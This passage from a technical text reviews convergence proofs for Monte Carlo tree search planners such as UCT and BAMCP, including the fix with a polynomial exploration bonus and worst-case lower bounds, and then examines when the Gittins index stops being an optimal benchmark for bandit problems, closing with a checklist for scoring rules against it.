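Guez and colleagues prove their theorem by mapping BAMCP onto the earlier planner POMCP. The proof that POMCP converges relies on Kocsis and Szepesvári's 2006 analysis of UCT. Shah, Xie and Xu explain a gap in that analysis in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019).

The bonus √(log N/Nₐ) comes from ordinary bandits, in which each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The chance that an average strays far from its true value then falls exponentially with the number of draws. Inside a tree, an arm's reward at one node depends on choices made at the nodes below, and those choices depend on everything the search has seen there. Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The search follows a single policy that keeps changing, and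 each stored value averages returns from all earlier versions of that policy.

The original proof of exponential concentration for these rewards too relies on a lemma that requires a kind of conditional independence the rewards do not have. That step is unlikely to be repairable, because Jean-Yves Audibert and colleagues showed in 2009 that even in an ordinary bandit the regret of this type of rule concentrates only polynomially. Bad runs are therefore considerably more common than the proof assumed.

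Shah and colleagues repair the result by changing the algorithm's bonus to one proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), where t counts the visits to the node and s the visits to the arm. At a hundred visits to the node, the factor t^(1/4) is 3.2, compared with 2.1 for the √(ln t) it replaces. At a million visits it is 32, compared with 3.7, so the new rule keeps exploring for much longer. They prove that the expected value at the root approaches the optimum with an error of order n^(−1/2) after n simulations, plus a term for errors in the values at the bottom of the tree.

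After t visits to a node, an arm whose value is Δ below the best has received about √t/Δ² of them. Each of those visits loses Δ in expected reward, so the node's average falls short of the optimum by about 1/(Δ√t). Quadrupling the number of simulations therefore halves the error, as in plain averaging.

The flaw in the proof removes the support for BAMCP's theorem, and in particular for the log N/N rate. Shah and colleagues do not show that UCT fails to converge. The flaw does not affect the lemma that lets BAMCP draw θ once at the root, because that lemma assumes nothing about how good the search is.

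### Random results, as belief trees have them

The first version of the repaired theorem covered only deterministic problems, where an action always leads to the same next state. It therefore did not cover belief trees, where each pull of an uncertain arm can succeed or fail. Two later papers cover the stochastic case.

Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, prove the n^(−1/2) rate for random transitions. The new step is a lemma that if the value estimates of the possible next states concentrate at some polynomial rate, then so does their average, weighted by how often each state came up. They note that the journal version of Shah and colleagues' paper handles random transitions by a general reduction, without writing out the algorithm.

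Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* by splitting each step into a choice and a random outcome. Their analysis requires the outcome probabilities to stay fixed during the search. A belief tree satisfies this because the success probability at each node is the posterior mean there, and root sampling produces successes at exactly that rate.

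Some mismatches with BAMCP remain. Both papers use the polynomial bonus, whereas BAMCP uses a logarithmic one. Both also assume a single best action, separated from the next by a strict gap. Two untried arms with the same prior violate this assumption at the root, though harmlessly, since either choice is right. The constants in both results depend on the smallest gap, and the table of beliefs above includes gaps of 0.0007 in an ordinary problem. Cömer and colleagues suggest that someone who can estimate the smallest gap could calculate how many simulations guarantee a near-optimal answer, but with gaps this small the number would be discouragingly large.

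The theorems also concern the value at the root more than the choice made there. Dam and colleagues distinguish the error in a planner's value estimate from the loss due to the action it recommends, and their final rate is for the value error. At Beta(17, 19), a planner's value estimate can be accurate to within 0.01 and still not show which arm to pull.

They also change how a node combines the values of its actions. The usual average is too low, because it includes visits to worse actions, while taking the maximum is too high, because it favours lucky estimates. A power mean lies between the two. It averages the p-th powers of the values and takes the p-th root, so p = 1 is the ordinary average and larger p moves towards the maximum. They tested it on FrozenLake, a grid-world with holes, in which the player moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The mean discounted rewards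 over 1,000 runs on the four-by-four version were:

| Simulations per step | UCT, logarithmic bonus | Polynomial bonus, p = 1 | Polynomial bonus, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 16,384 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 65,536 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 262,144 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

When there are few simulations, the choice of bonus hardly matters, but the power mean helps most, roughly halving the number of simulations needed for a given score. Even on a grid of 16 squares, scores were still rising at tens of thousands of simulations per step.

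Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) have since extended this method of proof, in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, to a decision-maker who dislikes variable outcomes. The decision-maker minimises (1/b) × ln E[exp(b × cost)], where a larger b means more aversion to risk. They prove convergence when next states are random. The n^(−1/2) rate still holds, but with a factor of exp(2bR) for costs of size up to R, so risk-averse planners need many more simulations. As b approaches zero, their bandit result reduces to that of Shah and colleagues.

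### Worst cases

A planner may need many simulations before its asymptotic convergence rate applies. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a problem in which UCT takes extremely long to find the best path. The player moves along a chain of D steps and may leave at any of them. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, and the reward falls by 1/D with each later exit. Never leaving gives the full reward of 1. All outcomes are deterministic.

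Every exploratory visit further along the chain ends at a worse exit, which lowers the average for going on. The search therefore rates leaving at once as best and returns to the chain only when the bonus forces it to. The same thing happens at each deeper node. With the logarithmic bonus, the number of simulations before the first full reward grows like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with D. With the bonus t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), it grows like an exponential of an exponential.

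Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found an oversight in the original proof for rewards between 0 and 1. They corrected it and extended the double-exponential bound to the selection rule used in the Go and chess programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The correction matters for trees of moderate depth. Applying their inequalities step by step for the polynomial bonus gives:

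| Depth D | Paths in a full binary tree of that depth | Simulations needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 524,288 |
| 25 | 34 million | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | more than 10^33,000 |

For D = 20, Coquelin and Munos gave a lower bound of 10^156,837 simulations, but the corrected argument guarantees only about half a million, fewer than an exhaustive search would take. Orseau and Munos print 2^1024 for D = 25, far more than their own formula yields at that depth. The required number of simulations does become enormous at slightly greater depths. With the logarithmic bonus this happens earlier, and their inequalities already require more than 10^7,500 simulations at D = 16.

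The polynomial bonus in this example is, up to a constant factor, the one for which Shah and colleagues proved the n^(−1/2) rate. The two results are compatible because the rate omits a constant that depends on the tree's depth and the size of the gaps, and this constant is extremely large for the chain.

These numbers shouldn't be read as a forecast for Bernoulli bandits, because the proofs concern one constructed chain with no randomness. Orseau and Munos remark that a random environment would complicate the analysis substantially. Belief trees are also easier to search in one respect, since a simulation that draws a high θ for an arm starts to earn successes from it straight away, without a long run of bad results first. And one result moves a posterior mean by less than 1/(n+1), so neighbouring beliefs have similar values. Coquelin and Munos's remedy, the BAST algorithm, uses this kind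 of smoothness to discard poor branches early. But the Beta(1, 2) example, where the search must look 15 pulls ahead, has a mild form of the chain's difficulty, and none of these papers gives an upper bound for BAMCP on bandits that would rule out a worse case.

### Other ways to plan, and what they guarantee

Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls the n^(−1/2) rate dispiriting and points out that a cruder method converges faster. This method treats each complete plan as a single arm and runs an ordinary bandit rule over the plans. Because the returns of a fixed plan are independent draws, the classical theory applies and the error falls as ln n/n, the rate the 2006 paper claimed for UCT.

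However, the error bound is proportional to the number of plans. With one known arm, one uncertain arm and ten pulls, the player can hold 55 different beliefs when choosing. A plan assigns an arm to each belief, so there are 2^55, or about 3.6 × 10^16, plans, and the rule has to try all of them before its guarantee applies. Chang's argument shows that planning by simulation is not always limited to a rate of n^(−1/2), but it doesn't provide a usable planner for bandits.

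*Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2016) describes TrailBlazer, an algorithm that gives up UCT's optimism. At each decision node, it keeps upper and lower limits for every action and discards an action once its upper limit falls below another's lower limit. Below a random result, it estimates values only as precisely as the node above can use. For example, if that node can use only ten samples from a branch, further samples there are wasted, however uncertain the branch remains.

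For two actions with two possible results each at γ = 0.95, the general guarantee for an error of ε requires on the order of (1/ε)^p samples, where p is between 13.5 and 27, depending on how many near-optimal branches the tree has. For uniform sampling, p is 29. Both require too many samples to be practical. But when the action gaps along near-optimal paths do not shrink towards zero, the number of samples falls to order 1/ε², the same as for estimating a simple average.

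Belief trees narrowly fail that condition. At Beta(α, α+2) with a known arm at 0.5, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the evidence count n grows, so the gaps over the whole tree have no positive lower bound. If the search stops after a couple of hundred pulls, the gaps do have one, apart from exact ties, but it is about the size of the gap at Beta(5, 7). A planner that tried to settle every node with a gap that small would use most of its simulations on choices worth less than a thousandth of a reward.

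## When is the Gittins index the wrong benchmark?

The tests in the last section took the arm with the higher index as the right answer. That is safe only under the theorem's assumptions, and many real problems break at least one of them. A clinical trial has a limited number of patients, and two drugs of the same class tend to succeed or fail together. Scully and Terenin call the optimality statement "rather fragile" and report that the bandit researcher Tor Lattimore called the setting it covers the "miraculous case".

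### A fixed end date

The greedy rule is optimal on the last pull, but the ordinary Gittins index doesn't depend on how many pulls remain. An untried arm therefore has the same index on the last pull as on the first.

The natural repair is a finite-horizon index. It is still the largest R/D over all stopping rules, but the rules may use no more than the pulls that remain. Without discounting, D is simply the expected number of pulls. Villar and colleagues tabulate this index for different numbers of remaining pulls, and it falls towards the posterior mean as time runs out:

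| Pulls left | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(2, 3) | Beta(6, 6) | Higher index of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end date, γ = 0.99 | 0.8699 | 0.6726 | 0.6504 | Beta(2, 3) |
| 80 | 0.8558 | 0.6552 | 0.6380 | Beta(2, 3) |
| 40 | 0.8107 | 0.6067 | 0.6075 | Beta(6, 6) |
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.4000 | 0.5000 | Beta(6, 6) |

Following the finite-horizon Gittins index is optimal when the only alternative is a known arm, as Bradt and colleagues showed in 1956. With two uncertain arms, it can be suboptimal. A 2012 paper claimed otherwise without proof, but *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives a counterexample with only two pulls.

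Lattimore's arms give normally distributed rewards with variance 1. The belief about the first arm's mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The belief about the second has mean m and variance ½. With two pulls left the indices are 0.1952 and m + 0.1127, so the index rule starts with the second arm once m is above 0.0825. The exact values of the two openings are

first arm first: E[ max(m, X) ], where X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2

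second arm first: m + E[ max(0, m + Y) ], where Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/6

Here X and m + Y are the posterior means after one pull. The two values are equal at m = 0.1165, so for any m between 0.0825 and 0.1165 the index rule opens with the wrong arm. The loss is largest just above m = 0.0825, at about 0.035 over the two pulls.

The same thing happens with Beta beliefs. Take an untried arm, Beta(1, 1), and an arm at Beta(6, 5), with two undiscounted pulls left. Their finite-horizon indices are 0.5556 and 0.5588, so the index rule pulls the second arm, and so does the greedy rule. But starting with the untried arm is worth

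1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 6/11 = 1.106

and starting with the other is worth

6/11 + 6/11 × 7/12 + 5/11 × 1/2 = 1.091

The Gittins index fails because it no longer stays the same for an arm that isn't pulled. If the player pulls Beta(6, 5) first, the untried arm's index falls from 0.5556 to 0.50, because only one pull is left and no later pull could use what the player learns from it.

### How close the finite-horizon index comes

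The loss in these examples is small, and it was also small in simulations. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, compared the finite-horizon index with the exact optimum for two Bernoulli arms with flat priors. In a million simulated games, for horizons of up to 70 pulls, the index rule's average regret stayed close to that of the optimal policy. Lattimore made a similar comparison with two normal arms and 2,000 pulls and found the two policies almost indistinguishable. He also proved that, with two arms, the Bayes-optimal policy has the same kind of regret guarantee as the index rule, one that grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls.

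Both experiments used two arms because the optimum is easy to compute in that case, so they provide little evidence about ten arms. Jacko also warns that comparisons at the small horizons common in academic papers give different conclusions from those at the moderate horizons common in practice.

In Villar and colleagues' trial of 148 patients, described earlier, the finite-horizon index averaged 70.7 successes. That is about half a success more than the ordinary index at γ = 0.99 and three more than the greedy rule.

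### Other ways of weighting the future

A fixed end date is a form of non-geometric discounting, with weights 1, 1, …, 1, 0. Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt showed in 1985 that the index theorem holds in general only for geometric weights. The prevailing-charge proof relies on geometric weights to account for interruptions.

An uncertain end date restores the theorem only if the chance of stopping is the same at every step. Suppose a project will end after either 10 or 1,000 pulls, with equal chances. The first ten rewards have weight 1 and the rest have weight ½. A player who reaches pull 11 knows that 990 pulls remain and should explore more than at pull 9. Lattimore suggests that a power-law distribution would often be a more natural model of an unknown end date than the exponential distribution that leads to discounting, but it makes the analysis much harder.

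### Correlated arms

An arm's Gittins index does not account for what a pull reveals about other arms. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each of two arms is equally likely to pay 1 on every pull or never pay. If the arms are independent, each has an index of 0.909, so a known arm paying 0.92 per pull is the right choice, with a total discounted reward of 9.2.

Now suppose that exactly one of the two pays. Each arm considered alone looks the same as before, so its index is still 0.909 and the index rule still takes the known arm. But one pull of either unknown arm identifies the good one. Half the time the player finds it on the first pull and collects 10. Otherwise the player switches after one step and collects 9, for an average of 9.5.

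Some researchers use the index even when options are correlated. Scully and Terenin apply it to Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. Similar inputs have similar values in this setting. The index performs strongly there, but it can't be used to prove which choice is optimal.

### Switching costs

Banks and Sundaram (1994) proved in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* that no index is optimal in general when switching arms has a cost. This holds even if the cost is the same for every arm and the index can depend on whether the arm is currently in use.

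The penalty for returning to an arm matters only if the player might return. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the player is on an arm with a known mean reward of 0.87. The other arm's success probability is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and there is no penalty for switching to it.

- If returning to the current arm is free, trying the challenger is worth 5 + ½ × 0.9 × 8.7 = 8.92. Staying is worth 8.70, so the player should switch.
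- If returning costs 1, trying the challenger is worth 5 + ½ × 0.9 × 7.7 = 8.47, so the player should stay.

An index would therefore have to rank the current arm below the challenger when returning is free and above it when returning costs 1. Since the challenger is the same in both cases, the current arm's index would have to rise with the cost of returning. But if the challenger is instead a second known arm that is free to switch to, the player should switch if it pays more than 0.87 and stay if it pays less, whatever returning would cost, because a player who leaves one known arm for a better one never goes back. The current arm's rank among the known arms therefore has to stay the same whatever the cost, and no index can meet both requirements.

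An index policy can still be optimal when each arm has a cost only on its first pull, as in Weitzman's box problem. For repeated switching costs, *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* describes a pair of indices due to Asawa and Teneketzis, one for continuing with an arm and one for switching to it. These indices only partly characterise the optimal policy.

### Arms that change while nobody pulls them

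Suppose one arm pays 0.9 per pull but stops paying for good if the player ever skips it, and another pays 1 once and then nothing. At γ = 0.9, an index calculated from each arm's own payments is 0.9 for the first and 1 for the second. A player who follows the index earns 1 in total, while one who stays with the first arm earns a discounted total of 9.

Peter Whittle named such problems restless bandits in 1988 and proposed an index for them. Villar and colleagues explain that this index does not exist for every restless problem and that, where it exists, following it need not be optimal, although it has usually come close. The problem with an end date is restless because the number of remaining pulls falls whether or not a given arm is pulled. Niño-Mora, in *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, treats it as a restless bandit to derive an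 index policy. For Bernoulli arms, the resulting Whittle index is the finite-horizon index tabulated above.

An index remains optimal in some exceptions. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2013) studies a risky arm whose expected return rises when the player chooses it and falls when the player chooses the safe arm, just as a skill grows with use and fades without it. Under a condition on how the returns change, the optimal strategy is a stopping rule with an index of the same form as Gittins's.

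### Several pulls at once, and late results

If each step allows two pulls of different arms, pulling the two arms with the highest indices can be wrong. Suppose arms A and B each give a reward of 1 on their first pull and nothing afterwards, while arm C gives 0.95 on each of its first two pulls and nothing afterwards. The indices are 1, 1 and 0.95. At γ = 0.9, the index rule pulls A and B together, then C in each of the next two steps, for a total discounted reward of 3.62. Pulling C with A and then C with B gives 3.71. The index rule does worse because C can be pulled only once per step, so the other pull in each of its last two steps earns nothing.

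Results can also arrive late. Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, point out that an index rule needs each patient's outcome before the next patient is treated. They tested the effect of delay on Thompson sampling in a trial of 116 patients with normally distributed outcomes. Updating the allocation probabilities only after every 20 patients lowered the mean outcome from 0.400 to 0.382. Equal randomisation gave 0.272, and the best treatment 0.545.

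### What to measure against instead

For two Bernoulli arms with an end date, or three over a short horizon, the obvious benchmark is the exact optimum, which a program like Jacko's computes by working backwards from the last pull. Jacko recommends scoring other rules with the same recursion, replacing the maximum in Bellman's equation with the rule's choice in each belief state. This gives the rule's expected reward without simulation noise, which helps when the differences are as small as those in the last section.

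With more arms, the finite-horizon index is a strong benchmark, but it takes longer to compute because each number of remaining pulls needs its own table. Kaufmann computed it for Bernoulli arms up to 1,000 pulls, and Lattimore's method for normal arms reaches about 10,000. Comparing a planner with this index does not show how far the planner is from optimal, even if the planner beats it.

Whittle's approach gives an upper bound on the optimum by relaxing the limit on pulls. The player may pull any number of arms at each step, but pays a fee λ for every pull and gets back λ for every pull that the original rules allow. A player who keeps to the original rules breaks even on fees, so the best value in the relaxed game is at least the best value in the original. The relaxed game is also easy to solve, because without the limit each arm becomes a separate problem.

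In the two-pull example with Beta(1, 1) and Beta(6, 5), a fee of 0.5556 gives the tightest bound. At that fee, the refunds total 1.111, the untried arm is worth nothing and the other arm is worth 0.005, so the bound is 1.116. The true optimum is 1.106, but the bound alone is enough to show that a plan worth 1.106 is within 1 per cent of the optimum.

For long games, another benchmark is the asymptotic growth of regret. Kaufmann builds on Lai's result that even the best policy's average regret grows in proportion to (ln T)², where T is the number of pulls. For two Bernoulli arms with flat priors, her formula gives a leading term of (ln T)²/6, or about 8 at T = 1,000. Because the formula is asymptotic, the regret at any particular T may differ from this term.

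### The wrong prior

Even when all its assumptions hold, the Gittins index is optimal only on average over the player's prior beliefs. In the earlier example, where the known arm has a mean reward of 0.58 and γ = 0.75, a player with a flat prior expects trying the untried arm to add about 0.08 to the known arm's total discounted reward of 2.32. But if such arms really come from a Beta(1, 2) distribution, with a mean of 1/3, the correct index is 0.426 and the player should never try one. A player who keeps the flat prior tries it anyway and loses about 0.25, three times what the trial would have gained had the prior been right.

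More data do not always correct a bad prior. In a prediction problem, observations arrive regardless of one's beliefs and gradually outweigh the prior, but in a bandit problem the player's beliefs determine which arms get pulled. An arm with too pessimistic a prior may therefore never get the pulls that would correct it. Lattimore proves that, for normal arms, the finite-horizon index rule eventually recovers from any such prior as the horizon grows, but he expects finite-time regret to be high. A prior that gives unusually low regret when one arm is best must give significantly higher regret when another is.

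*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning (2023)* looks for the prior that is worst for a player who knows it and responds optimally. For Bernoulli bandits, the paper computes that optimal response with the Gittins index. It fixes one arm's Beta prior and shows how the regret changes as the other arm's prior varies.

### Choosing γ for a problem that ends

People often use the ordinary Gittins index for finite-horizon problems because it needs only one table. In this use, the discount factor γ is a proxy for the number of pulls left. Smith and Villar stress that it should not express a preference for earlier patients over later ones. They left the finite-horizon index out of their study because, in most trials, the ordinary index with a suitably chosen γ performed almost identically.

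For a rare disease, where at most N patients will ever need treatment, they suggest choosing γ so that γ^N is close to zero. This seems to discount the future too heavily at the start. With N = 100 and a final weight of 0.01, γ is 0.955, which corresponds to an expected game of only 22 pulls. Near the end, the same γ discounts the future too little.

One could instead set γ to 1 − 1/r when r pulls remain. The discounted game then has an expected length of r pulls, and γ is 0 on the last pull, which gives the greedy rule. For an untried arm, interpolating between the indices at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 gives roughly 0.85 with 80 pulls left and 0.80 with 40, compared with finite-horizon indices of 0.856 and 0.811. The values are close enough to suggest the rule would do well, but this is a rough check on one belief, not a test of the whole policy.

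### Checks before scoring a rule against the index

1. **Prior.** Compute the index from the same Beta prior as the rule or planner under test, and draw the test arms from that prior too.
2. **Discount factor.** Use the same γ for the index, the planner and the score. A planner that cuts off its simulations early is in effect solving a shorter game.
3. **Reward.** Score discounted reward, over enough pulls that the remaining weight is negligible. If the quantity of interest is total successes by a fixed date, compare with the exact optimum or the finite-horizon index.
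4. **Ties.** Accept either arm when two indices are equal, or closer together than the accuracy of the table. Equal posterior means are not a tie in this sense.
5. **Value lost.** Report the expected reward that the wrong choices cost along with the share of choices that match.
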